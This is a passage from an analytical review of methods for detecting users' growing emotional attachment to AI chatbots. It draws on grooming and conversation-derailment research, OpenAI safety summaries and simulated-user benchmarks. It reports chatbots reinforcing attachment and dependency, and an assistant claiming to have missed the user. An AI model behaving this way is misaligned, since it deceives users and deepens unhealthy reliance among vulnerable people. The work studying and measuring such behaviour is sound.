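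Mehta and colleagues suggest similar models for "relational over-attachment". Such a model would help protect privacy because it needs only a yes or no for each message, not its text. It could also help separate the user's drift from the assistant's. The main obstacle is the amount of data required. The 19 people's logs averaged more than 20,000 messages each, and 15% of the users' messages endorsed a delusion. Nobody could estimate four half-lives from a museum user with four cues. Mehta and colleagues also warn that their present system isn't suitable for diagnosis, screening a population or automated enforcement.

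### Having a language model read the history

A language model can read the whole conversation and judge whether the relationship has changed, without a list of cues with fixed weights. For example, it could recognise that the museum user mentions Dana as if the assistant already knew who that was. This assumes that the model can find a few relevant sentences in a long history and interpret them correctly. More context doesn't settle every case, as Chen found with middling replies.

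Rereading the whole conversation at each turn takes a lot of compute, so a provider might have the model keep notes instead. Notes on the museum conversation might record that the user gave the assistant a nickname on day 4, confided in it on day 13 and asked whether it had missed them on day 24. A model that read these notes with message 11 could see the pattern without reading the 20 turns of editing. But the model taking notes has to decide what matters before there is a pattern, and it might reasonably leave out the nickname because it seems trivial on day 4.

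OpenAI already uses notes for more urgent risks. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and distinguishes them from ChatGPT's general memory. Mental health experts helped OpenAI decide when to create a summary and how long the information should remain relevant.

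The company reported these gains, in tests designed to imitate high-risk conversations:

| Type of risk | Improvement within one long conversation | Improvement across conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 39% |
| Harm to others | 16% | 52% |

The figures across conversations are for GPT-5.5 Instant, which was then ChatGPT's default model. They are hard to interpret because the announcement doesn't give the starting rates. An improvement of 50% could mean going from 20% safe replies to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. The figures also measure how ChatGPT replied, which depends on its training as well as on whether it recognised the risk.

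In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a summary could influence replies in several later conversations. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI named biology and cyber safety as areas it might explore next, and there is no sign that it has since extended the summaries to emotional reliance. However, *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* lists emotional reliance as one of three areas in which OpenAI improved ChatGPT's replies, and the company's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a benchmark for it. Training a model to reply well to signs of reliance helps when the signs appear in the current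 conversation, but summaries could also help when the signs are spread over months.

Extending OpenAI's summaries to cover emotional reliance would be difficult. A statement of suicidal intent is worth recording by itself, but notes on emotional reliance would have to include many harmless remarks in case they later formed a pattern. OpenAI would also have to keep these notes for months, which conflicts with its aim of keeping the summaries narrow and temporary.

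Numerical scores can be combined with written descriptions. In *Explainable Detection of Depression Status Shifts from User Digital Traces*, Belcastro, Gervino and colleagues (2026) used classifiers to score the severity of depression in people's social media posts. They averaged the scores by day, smoothed them and divided each person's history into segments. A language model then described each segment. This method covered more of the person's history and was more sensitive to changes than having a language model write a report directly from the posts.

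To find the segments, their program draws a straight line from the first day's score to the last and splits the history at the day furthest from the line. It repeats this until there are ten segments. Because the number is fixed, the program will find up to nine change points even in an uneventful history. The smoothing also uses scores from later days, so the method is better suited to reviewing past conversations than to live alerts. A drift detector could use the approach to help human reviewers, who could read a few descriptions and then check the messages around each change.

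### Using a model's output probabilities

All the methods so far work from text that the user or the assistant has already written. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) introduces GAUGE, which instead uses the probabilities that a language model calculates for possible next words as it writes. GAUGE looks up the probabilities of words from an emotion dictionary, averages them over the reply, and compares the result with a pattern learned from dialogues that people had labelled safe or harmful. A reply could therefore score as risky without containing any of the risky words. The main model calculates these probabilities anyway, so GAUGE added only 2–3% to the running time.

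The results are modest. On a test of harmful replies that depend on context, the best version had a 67% chance of ranking a harmful dialogue above a safe one, compared with 50% for guessing. Its F1 score of 0.64 was only slightly higher than the 0.63 that an older classifier of abusive language scored on the same test, even though that classifier's ranking was no better than guessing.

GAUGE looked far better on 299 requests that were unsafe for children, missing 6% while a standard safety classifier missed 97%. But this test measures only misses, so a system that flagged every message would get a perfect score.

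GAUGE also scores each reply separately, so a provider would still have to combine the scores over time, perhaps with a running total. Park and colleagues point out that a supportive reply such as "I understand why you feel hopeless" might score as risky because it contains negative emotional words. The opposite error seems likely with attachment. In the museum conversation, the assistant cheerfully claimed to have looked forward to the user's return, which a system trained mainly to recognise distress could easily miss.

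### Whether drift is gradual

People often remember their relationships as changing at particular moments, although the word "drift" suggests slow movement. In *Turning Points in Developing Romantic Relationships*, Baxter and Bullis (1986) interviewed both partners in 40 couples separately and collected 759 turning points. The partners agreed on only about half of them, and about half of all 759 involved explicit talk about the relationship.

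These interviews can't show how common sudden changes are, because the researchers asked people to identify turning points. People may also remember a slow change as a single event. Still, the findings suggest that many turning points would be hard to detect. A change that the user never mentions may leave little trace in the text. If partners often disagree about what changed their relationship, a labeller reading transcripts will probably disagree with the user too.

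*Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026) looked for both slow and sudden change in conversations with an AI system. Over ten sessions, 24 students talked for about five minutes a day to a voice agent with a memory. After each session, they rated five aspects of the relationship. Only their comfort with self-disclosure rose reliably, by 0.081 points per session on a seven-point scale, or about 0.7 points over the study. Ratings of familiarity, enjoyment, conversation quality and how well the agent seemed to remember showed no reliable trend.

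The researchers also counted "crashes" and "surges". They defined a crash as a change between sessions more than one standard deviation below the average change, and a surge as a change more than one standard deviation above it. Depending on the aspect, 9–17% of changes were crashes and 14–23% were surges.

These counts don't establish that relationships change in jumps. In any bell-shaped set of changes, about 16% lie beyond one standard deviation on each side, so ordinary variation in people's ratings would produce similar figures. The shape of the distribution is better evidence. Changes in enjoyment included more extreme values than a bell curve would, especially large drops, so enjoyment may sometimes jump. The case for sudden changes in familiarity is weak because those changes were close to a bell curve.

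Interviews with the students give a clearer example. The agent forgot the name of one participant's cat and repeated questions it had already asked. After that, the participant stopped trying to build a relationship and treated the sessions as speaking practice. The participant's view of the agent changed after one mistake, and a slope fitted to all ten sessions would have obscured when it happened.

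Sumida and colleagues then tried to detect crashes and surges from the students' words, voices and faces. They measured success by average precision across all thresholds, for which guessing scores about the base rate. Averaged across the five aspects, the detector scored 0.14 for crashes, which made up 13% of changes, and 0.22 for surges, which made up 17%. It was therefore close to guessing for crashes and somewhat better for surges, though part of the difference between the two scores comes from the higher base rate of surges.

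Predicting a crash from earlier sessions worked slightly better than recognising it in the session where it happened. For comfort with self-disclosure, the score was 0.196 using only earlier sessions and 0.073 when the current session was included, with a base rate of 9%. Sumida and colleagues suggest that some crashes follow a gradual departure from the person's usual behaviour. If so, looking for slow changes could help anticipate sudden ones. But there were 351 candidate features and only 18 crashes of this kind, so the result needs testing in a larger study.

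If relationships do change suddenly, a fitted slope is the worst method for finding the change because it turns a jump into a gentle rise. Smoothing blurs the date of the change. A running total works well if the new behaviour lasts, since its formula assumes an abrupt change from one cue rate to another. A hidden-stage model can also represent a jump if it lets users skip stages. Picano and Niyato's simulated users moved up or down one stage at a time, so their model would need several turns to represent someone who went straight from practical use to attachment.

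Having a language model read the text is probably the best option when the user announces the change, as in "I think I'm falling in love with you". Counting that message as just one more cue would badly understate its significance. But this method depends on the user mentioning the change in the conversation, and the student with the cat apparently explained it only to the interviewers.

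## What forecasting of quarrels and detection of grooming have shown

Researchers in two older fields also look for relationships that change over a conversation. Some forecast when an online discussion will turn into a quarrel, and others detect adults who groom children. Both can check their work against outcomes such as a comment removed by a moderator or a criminal conviction, so their results give some idea of how well a drift detector might work if it had good labels.

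### Early signs of a quarrel

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Conversations Gone Awry*, tried to predict from the first two comments whether a civil discussion between Wikipedia editors would end in a personal attack. They used 1,270 conversations, pairing each one that ended in an attack with one from the same discussion page that stayed civil, so that a program couldn't succeed just by learning which subjects cause more arguments.

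Attacks were more likely when the opening comment asked a direct question or began a sentence with "you". Greetings, thanks and hedges such as "it seems" were more common in discussions that stayed civil. When the future attacker spoke first, the other editor often pushed back and also used "you" frequently, so both editors' language contained warning signs.

Given pairs of conversations, a program using these signs correctly picked the one that would go wrong in 61.6% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding scores from a toxicity classifier raised this to 64.9%. Volunteers reached 72%, so even people can learn only a limited amount from the first exchange. A drift detector couldn't reuse the signs unchanged, since bluntness can reflect closeness too.

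### Updating the forecast after every comment

Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trouble on the Horizon*, built a model that forecasts whether a conversation will end in an attack and revises its forecast after each comment. The model first learned how comments tend to follow one another, using about a million unlabelled Wikipedia conversations, and then learned from labelled ones which conversations end in attacks. It gave a warning as soon as the estimated risk passed a threshold.

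The labelled data consisted of 4,188 conversations from Wikipedia and 6,842 from ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum, and half of them ended badly. On Wikipedia the model was right 66.5% of the time, but it gave warnings in 44.1% of the conversations that stayed civil. Its correct warnings came an average of three comments before the attack. More than half came at least three hours before, which could give a moderator enough time to step in.

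Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, compared 13 models, including the 2019 model, on the same data. Gemma2 9B, an open language model that they trained for the task, did best overall. It reached 69.2% on Wikipedia and 71.0% on a larger Reddit collection, where the 2019 model reached 62.8%. None of the 13 had more than 14 billion parameters, so today's much larger models might do better.

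Surprisingly, Gemma2 lost only 2.3 points of accuracy on Reddit when it could see nothing but the latest comment. The history mattered more for withdrawing a warning. Tran and colleagues measured this with "recovery":

recovery = share of conversations with a rightly withdrawn warning − share with a wrongly withdrawn one

Gemma2 scored +1.8 percentage points when given the whole conversation and −4.7 when given only the latest comment. Without the history, it often withdrew its warning when an attack was still coming.

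### Waiting before raising an alarm

People are better than these models at avoiding false alarms. In *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026), nine volunteers read Reddit conversations one comment at a time and decided after each whether to raise an alarm. In their second round, the volunteers were about as accurate as Gemma2 but wrongly flagged 15.6% of civil conversations, compared with the model's 36.2%. They caught only 55.6% of attacks.

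On average, the volunteers raised alarms at a lower estimated risk than the model did, so they weren't simply waiting for more tension. But the risk fell immediately after only 24% of their alarms, compared with 61% of the model's, which suggests that they could sense when an argument was about to calm down.

Kim and colleagues imitated this by having a language model write ten possible next replies whenever the risk passed the threshold. If at least eight of the ten would bring the risk back down, the system waited for the real reply. These are the results on the larger Reddit collection:

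| System | Accuracy | Attacks forecast | Civil conversations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 | 70.9% | 76.1% | 34.3% |
| Gemma2 with waiting | 70.9% | 68.4% | 26.7% |
| Gemma2 with a stricter threshold | 70.0% | 66.8% | 26.7% |

Waiting reduced false alarms substantially, but a stricter threshold gave much of the same benefit. At the same rate of false alarms, waiting caught only 1.6 percentage points more of the attacks than the stricter threshold did. The threshold had an unfair advantage, though, because the researchers chose it using the test data.

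None of these systems is accurate enough to act alone. If only 1% of conversations ended in an attack, rather than half, just 2–3% of Gemma2's warnings would be right, with or without waiting.

Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026) point out in *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* that existing forecasters often struggle on platforms they weren't trained on. They trained models to forecast attacks and also to recognise what each comment does, such as complain or agree. The second task helped particularly when training data were scarce or came from another platform.

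Yuan and colleagues also judged each conversation by its average forecast instead of its highest, so that one odd forecast couldn't determine the result. However, an average can hide a recent change.

Another option is to train the forecaster on unfinished conversations so that it learns to warn earlier. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021), in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, found that this lowered F1 only slightly on high-quality data but greatly reduced performance on noisy data. That is discouraging for detecting drift, because even careful labellers often disagree about it.

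### Detecting grooming early

Online grooming means building an emotional connection with a child in order to abuse them sexually. It resembles drift more closely than quarrelling does, because the early messages can look like ordinary friendship and a chat may run to thousands of messages.

Researchers often describe grooming in stages. *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone* summarises an account by O'Connell that recurs in similar forms in later research, but notes that the stages don't always occur in order. *Understanding cyber grooming in children and adolescents* adds that online contact may speed up the process. A detector that required each stage in turn could therefore miss real cases, and the same caution applies to the five proposed stages of drift.

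*Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (Vogt, Leser and Akbik, 2021) describes a detector that works during a chat. A language model classifies the latest 50 messages as grooming or not, and repeats this as new messages arrive. The system gives a warning when more than five of the last ten classifications are positive, so a single positive classification can't trigger it. The best version had an F1 score of 0.89, and its median warning came after 18 messages. The median length of the complete grooming chats was about 1,000 messages.

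### What a late warning costs

F1 treats a warning at message 18 and one at message 1,000 as equally good. Vogt and colleagues therefore used latency-weighted F1, which reduces the score when warnings come late:

penalty = 2 / (1 + e^(−p(m − 1))) − 1

speed = 1 − the median penalty

latency-weighted F1 = F1 × speed

Here m is the number of messages before the warning, and p sets how fast the penalty grows. A warning after the first message has no penalty. Vogt and colleagues set p to about 0.0123, which makes the penalty 0.5 at message 90. Suppose two detectors each correctly identify three grooming chats:

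| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages before each warning | 10, 30, 90 | 60, 120, 200 |
| Median penalty | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| Speed | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Latency-weighted F1 | 0.66 | 0.34 |

Detector A scores nearly twice as high as detector B despite having a lower F1. But because the measure uses the median, A would get the same score if its slowest warning came after 900 messages instead of 90. Anyone using the measure should also report the slowest warnings.

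The choice of p is partly arbitrary. Vogt and colleagues chose message 90 because the median labelled chat had about 20 grooming messages by then. The standard deviation was about 200 messages, so 90 is early for some chats and late for others.

Measuring lateness only in messages would also work badly for some chatbot users. In the museum conversation, the running total described earlier raised its alarm at message 11. The penalty for that would be only 0.06, although a month had passed. A measure of lateness for drift would probably need to count days as well.

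### Why the grooming results look better than they are

In *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, An, Ryu and colleagues (2025) retested Vogt and colleagues' approach by running it message by message. It caught all 69 grooming chats in the test, but only about 22% of its warnings were right, compared with 82% in the original test.

The lower base rate explains most of this drop. Both tests used 11,733 ordinary chat segments, but the original test combined them with 1,426 segments of grooming chats, while the retest combined them with 69 whole grooming chats. The reported scores imply that the system wrongly flagged between 2% and 3% of ordinary segments in both tests.

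An and colleagues also applied a stricter measure, which counts a warning as correct only if it comes at a message that labellers had marked as risky. Precision fell to about 5%, because most warnings in grooming chats came at messages that labellers considered harmless. The grooming chats and the ordinary ones came from different sources, so the system may have partly learned to recognise the source instead of grooming, which would explain some of its speed.

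An and colleagues trained their own detector on labels for individual messages, rewarding it more for waiting for a risky message than for warning too soon. It was slower to warn, but it wrongly flagged only about 0.5% of ordinary segments.

Even a 0.5% false-alarm rate could be too high in practice, because the ordinary segments averaged only 36 messages. If every 36 messages carried an independent 0.5% risk of a false alarm, an ordinary conversation of 2,000 messages would have about a 24% chance of at least one. Researchers can't measure the actual rate without complete ordinary conversations, which Vogt and colleagues couldn't obtain.

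The ordinary segments also came largely from strangers chatting online and included few close relationships, so a detector trained on them can learn little about how grooming differs from a deep friendship. Drift researchers would face the same problem if they compared attached users only with people asking for help with spreadsheets.

The grooming chats have a different weakness because nearly all come from an archive in which adult volunteers posed as children to help the authorities convict offenders. Vogt and colleagues cite research suggesting that these chats lack the coercion found in real cases. *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (2025) says that their use in place of real chats is contested.

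*Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (2025) tests models separately on chats with decoys, police officers and real victims, and warns that models trained on unrepresentative chats may be unreliable. Studies of drift that rely on simulated users have a similar weakness.

Vogt and colleagues say that their models aren't ready for real use, where a missed case could leave a child in danger and a false alarm could bring the police to an innocent person.

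### Roblox's Sentinel

Sentinel, a system from the gaming platform Roblox, shows how a company can look for patterns across many messages. Roblox (2025) explains that friendly, supportive messages can take on a different meaning over a longer history, especially between users of different ages. According to the documentation for Roblox's *Sentinel*, the system works in three steps:

1. It collects a user's recent messages.
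2. It scores each message by how similar its meaning is to known examples.
3. It combines the scores using statistics such as skewness, which measures how lopsided a set of numbers is.

Skewness is high when most scores are low and a few are much higher. In the museum conversation, the four cues had invented attachment scores of 0.15, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.60. If the other eight messages each scored 0.02, the skewness would be about 1.3, where 0 means symmetrical. Skewness therefore suits conversations in which a user mixes occasional cues with editing. But if every message were intimate, the skewness might be near zero, so a drift detector would need to check the average too. Skewness also ignores the order of the messages.

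Sentinel prioritises finding as many real cases as possible over avoiding false flags, and passes the cases it flags on for closer investigation. Roblox says it helped the company make about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2025. PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources Sentinel AI to detect harmful chat messages* puts the volume at more than six billion messages a day, which works out at roughly one report per 900 million messages.

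The number of reports shows that Sentinel finds cases worth passing on, but not how many it misses or how many innocent people it flags. Roblox released Sentinel as open-source software while facing lawsuits that accuse the company of failing to protect children (*Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators*, The Star, 2025).

### Applying this work to relationships with chatbots

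Drift researchers could adopt much of the testing procedure. They could replay whole conversations one message at a time, updating the detector's forecast after each message, and record when it first gives a warning and whether it later withdraws it. The test set should include long, affectionate conversations that did the user no harm. Waiting for more evidence is also likely to do less harm than it does with quarrels, because drift usually takes weeks, whereas an attack may be three comments away.

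The detectors themselves would be much less useful, because they were trained on events that have no equivalent in most chatbot relationships. A personal attack or an attempt to abuse a child is clearly bad, but people don't agree on what would count as a bad outcome of a relationship with a chatbot. Sentinel was trained on past violations of Roblox's child-endangerment rules, but the museum user breaks no rule by cancelling on Dana, and neither the user nor the assistant necessarily intends harm.

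The biggest difference from this earlier work is that one of the two parties is the AI system being monitored. Kim and colleagues had to guess what a stranger would write next, whereas a provider can generate the assistant's next reply before sending it. The provider could then forecast how the user might respond to that reply and to a more reserved one. But acting on the forecast makes it harder to check. If the assistant sends the reserved reply and the user keeps seeing friends, the provider can't tell whether the user would have withdrawn from them otherwise.

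## Testing a detector

Relational drift leaves no record, such as a removed comment or a criminal conviction, to check a detector against. Whoever tests one first has to decide what counts as a correct answer, and the detector's scores depend heavily on that decision.

### What counts as a correct answer

A tester could check a detector against annotators' labels, users' own reports, or later measures of how users are doing. For the museum conversation, these sources could easily disagree. An annotator might label message 11, where the user cancels on Dana, as a sign that the assistant is displacing a friend. The user might describe Robin as a handy proofreader with a silly name. Six months later, the user might be seeing Dana every week, or might have lost touch with her for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

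Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, found large differences of this kind. They surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, and 237 of them donated their chats. The share of people who used chatbots for companionship depended on how the researchers measured it:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Chose companionship as their main use | 11.8% |
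| Described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" | 51.0% |
| Had at least one session that a language model classed as companionship (donors only) | 92.9% |

The survey question allowed only one main use, so someone who came for entertainment and also befriended the chatbot could report only one of these. The survey could therefore undercount companionship, while the transcripts probably overcount it, because 68.0% of sessions contained romantic role-play and some of that was only fiction.

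A detector that flagged exactly the donors with a companionship session would be perfect if it were scored against the transcripts. Its precision would be at most 13% (11.8 / 92.9) if it were scored against people's stated main use instead, assuming the donors resembled everyone else in the survey.

The 92.9% figure may be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues also report that 47.8% of donors who hadn't named companionship as their main use had such a session. Both figures can be right only if at least 86% of donors had named companionship, which seems unlikely when 11.8% of the whole sample did.

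Experts disagree too. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians judged whether replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable, and they agreed 71–77% of the time. If half the replies were desirable, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa would be only about 0.42 to 0.54.

The best evidence that classifier labels correlate with self-reports comes from OpenAI's part of the study by Phang and colleagues. They ran 25 classifiers on more than three million ChatGPT conversations and received survey answers from 4,076 users. For about 400 people, they had both survey answers and mostly English conversations. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend showed affection, attributed human qualities to it and sought support in a larger share of their conversations. This suggests that the classifiers work as a rough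 measure for groups, but it doesn't show that they can reliably classify an individual user.

The same classifiers did less well in a four-week trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. People who were lonelier at the start triggered the classifiers more often, but the researchers saw no similar pattern for people who started with higher emotional dependence or more problematic use. This is discouraging because dependence is much closer than loneliness to what a drift detector is meant to find. However, few participants were dependent, so the trial could easily have missed a link.

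### What the well-being studies show about cause

A detector can predict a bad outcome that the chatbot did not cause, but a provider that plans to change the assistant needs to know the cause. If people use companion chatbots more because they are already lonely, a detector may identify them accurately, yet making the assistant less warm might not help them.

In their platform analysis, Phang and colleagues followed heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. For each user with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a line to the daily share of conversations that triggered each classifier. Most lines were flat or falling, and a small minority rose. The researchers couldn't tell whether the assistant or events in people's lives had caused the rises.

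The falls are also hard to interpret, because some may just be a return to normal. Users joined the group only after being among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on some day, so the researchers began following them when they were unusually active.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the four-week trial in full. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 completed it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day.

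Random assignment makes it possible to estimate the effects of voice and topic, but not the effect of using a chatbot at all, because every participant used one. On average, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less by the end of the month, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. However, participants chose how long to talk, so longer use may not have caused these outcomes. The researchers adjusted for everyone's scores at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more.

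Even the comparison of voice and text isn't a clean experiment. With usage time held constant, people in the voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than those in the text group. But the voice affected usage time, which averaged 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.35 with text. Six minutes a day was therefore typical in one group and above average in the other, so comparing people with equal usage partly undoes the random assignment.

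Zhang and colleagues (Nature Human Behaviour, 2026) found that people who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being (a coefficient of −0.48), and the difference was larger among those who used chatbots intensively or disclosed a lot. People with fewer close contacts were also more likely to name companionship as their main use. The study surveyed each person only once, so the chatbots may have made people feel worse, or people who already felt worse may have sought them out.

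Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) quotes Diyi Yang, whose lab did the research, as saying that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". A single survey can't establish this, because it compares different people and doesn't follow the same people over time.

Across all users in the study, more intensive use went with higher well-being, but among people seeking companionship it went with lower well-being. A detector that treated heavy use as a danger sign would wrongly flag many contented users.

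For a stronger test, researchers could follow people for months, survey them repeatedly and randomly vary how the assistant behaves, as Kirk and colleagues did with relationship-seeking models. They could then check whether a detector's scores from the first two weeks predict later attachment better than the first survey does. They should also compare the detector's scores with a simple count of hours of use, since Phang and colleagues found that total usage time predicted emotional engagement better than any other factor.

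### Testing with simulated users

Few real conversations have a known outcome, so researchers often have a language model play the user. *CoMPASS* uses four invented users: a computer-science student, a fiction writer, a lawyer and a recently widowed retiree. Each begins with an ordinary request or small talk. In the attachment script, the user grows affectionate and seeks affection in return. In the dependency script, the user hands over decisions and treats the chatbot as a substitute for people. In a third script, the user attributes a mind to the chatbot, and a fourth combines the first three. In the control condition, the user does none of this.

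The researchers ran every combination five times with eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, producing 800 conversations of up to 12 exchanges. Two LLM judges scored each reply from 0 (maintains boundaries) to 3 (actively reinforces the user's behaviour). The main judge's scores showed all eight models reinforcing attachment more under the attachment script than in the control condition. Six did the same for dependency, and the two exceptions were Anthropic's Claude models.

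The second judge gave a rather different picture:

| Result | Main judge (Claude Sonnet 4) | Second judge (GPT-5.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Replies scored 0 | 52.4% | 8.9% |
| Significant increases under single scripts, out of 24 | 22 | 12 |
| Models with a significant increase under the combined script, out of 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Highest-scoring model's average divided by the lowest's | 7.1 | 2.4 |

The two judges ranked the models in almost the same order, with Claude Haiku 4.5 lowest and an older Grok model highest. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the size of any effect. A tester could reach very different conclusions depending on which judge's scores they treated as correct.

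The scripts are more useful than the scores for testing a detector, because the researchers know which users they told to escalate. But only escalating users could end a conversation early, so almost every control conversation ran to 12 exchanges, while many of the escalating ones were shorter. A detector could therefore appear to recognise attachment when it was responding to length.

### Four patterns of escalation

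Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, simulated 30 users with psychological vulnerabilities. They paired each of five vulnerabilities, such as depression and insecure attachment, with each of six aims, such as seeking reassurance or becoming dependent on the chatbot. Nine chatbots each talked to every user three times, making 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges.

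An LLM judge scored how concerning each reply was. The researchers then used k-means clustering, which groups similar items, to sort the conversations by how their scores changed. They describe four patterns:

- low risk, with almost no escalation;
- gradual escalation over many exchanges;
- early escalation, where concerning replies began after the first exchange and continued;
- recovery, where the risk rose and then fell.

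K-means produces as many groups as the analyst requests, so the four groups are a convenient summary and don't prove that four distinct kinds exist. They are still useful for testing, because a detector that looks for a steady rise could miss early escalation, and one that never lowers its estimate would get recovery wrong.

On average, concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, earlier and more sharply when users sought dependence. The design probably exaggerates this increase. The simulated user ended the conversation once it judged that the chatbot had made a clinically relevant mistake, so the worst reply would often come last.

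The clinical validation gives mixed support. Across 488 ratings by 27 clinicians, clinicians' ratings correlated at 0.49 with the judge's and at 0.41 with each other's. The judge was about as reliable as another clinician, but clinicians didn't agree very closely with each other. Weilnhammer and colleagues say their method is for comparing chatbots, not for predicting what will happen to an individual.

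### Falls that an average hides

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested three OpenAI models with fixed scripts. The scripts covered 14 emotional situations, each with ten user messages, and each model went through every situation five times. An automated tool scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six qualities, including empathy and recognising a crisis.

In one script, a lonely retiree becomes dependent on the chatbot. GPT-4o's score for recognising a crisis fell from 10.0 to 4.0 by the eighth reply, while GPT-5-mini's stayed at about 9.9. GPT-4o still averaged 8.91 across all the companionship scripts. In another script, where a 17-year-old discloses self-harm, GPT-4o scored worst early on, with 3.6 at the second and third replies, and averaged 6.76 overall.

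A detector's average accuracy could hide similar failures, so testers should report results by stage of the conversation. Keeman and Keeman's exact scores deserve less confidence. A chatbot gets 10 for recognising a crisis when there is none, so part of any later fall in its score reflects a harder task. Keeman and Keeman also had no human ratings to compare the scores with, and one of them founded the company that owns the scoring tool.

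### Whether scripted escalation resembles real drift

The simulated users in *CoMPASS* are unusually stubborn. They are instructed to feel a deep need to escalate, to continue when the chatbot suggests talking to other people, and never to change their minds. Keeman and Keeman's users can't react to the chatbot at all. Real users can take advice, get bored or make a new friend. Most of the heavy users whom Phang and colleagues followed showed no upward trend.

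The scripts also escalate very quickly. *CoMPASS* notes that documented cases of harm often involved months of daily use, and suggests that its 12 exchanges underestimate how far models would go. In a trial run of 36 exchanges, the older Grok model called the user "my beloved". The short scripts may underestimate the models' behavior, but fast escalation is probably easier for a detector to find than four cues scattered over a month of editing.

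Clinicians rated 80% of Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulated exchanges as broadly plausible or better. But individual exchanges can be realistic even if the way the conversation develops across them is not.

Simulated users are best for measuring what a detector misses. A tester can hide a few cues of drift among hundreds of proofreading requests, choose when the cues begin, and check whether the detector finds them. Testers need real conversations to measure false alarms, because these depend on the odd, affectionate and ambiguous things that real people write.

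### How rare the target is

OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of 0.15% of weekly users is still the main published figure for attachment to a general-purpose assistant. OpenAI gave no newer figure when it announced its safety summaries in May 2026.

At that rate, as explained earlier, false alarms outnumber correct flags even for a fairly accurate detector. With 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, a million users would produce 0.90 × 1,500 = 1,350 correct flags and 0.01 × 998,500 = 9,985 false alarms, so about 12% of the flags would be right. Better recall hardly helps, but fewer false alarms help a lot:

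| Recall | False alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99% | 1% | 1,485 | 9,985 | 13% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 750 | 999 | 43% |

The 0.15% estimate is uncertain. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. A classifier with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 1% of users even if nobody was attached, so OpenAI must have used one with a far lower rate or corrected for the errors. Only 4% of the example detector's flags would be right if the true rate of attachment were 0.05%, compared with 31% if it were 0.5%. The estimate also counts people who seem attached in a given week, whether or not their relationship with the AI is changing.

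The same detector would look far better on a companion app. If the target were people who mainly use chatbots for companionship, and they made up 11.8% of users (Zhang and colleagues' figure), about 92% of its flags would be right. But many of those people are doing fine.

Real cases are so rare that a tester who sampled ChatGPT users at random would need about 67,000 to find 100. Researchers therefore add extra cases to their test sets, as Nguyen and colleagues did, and should then recalculate precision for ordinary traffic. Small tests also can't establish a low false alarm rate. If a detector flags none of 300 harmless users, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless users with none flagged.

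### Repeated checks and second stages

A provider would probably check its users every week. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 41% of harmless users would be falsely flagged at least once in a year (1 − 0.99⁵²). In the example, that is about 406,000 people.

In practice, the errors wouldn't be independent. If the detector misread the same people every week, it would wrongly flag only 9,985 people in a year, but it would flag each of them 52 times. The real pattern is probably between these two cases, so a tester should report both how many people get a false alarm in a year and how often those people get another.

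Phang and colleagues offer a correction for the similar problem with long conversations, described earlier, where one false flag can mark the whole conversation. It is the chance that a random sample of K messages would include at least one flagged message:

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here N is the number of messages, m is the number flagged, and C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. With K = 10, a conversation with two flags in 200 messages scores 0.098 instead of 1. The adjustment lowered the scores of the heaviest users in the trial, but the overall pattern remained.

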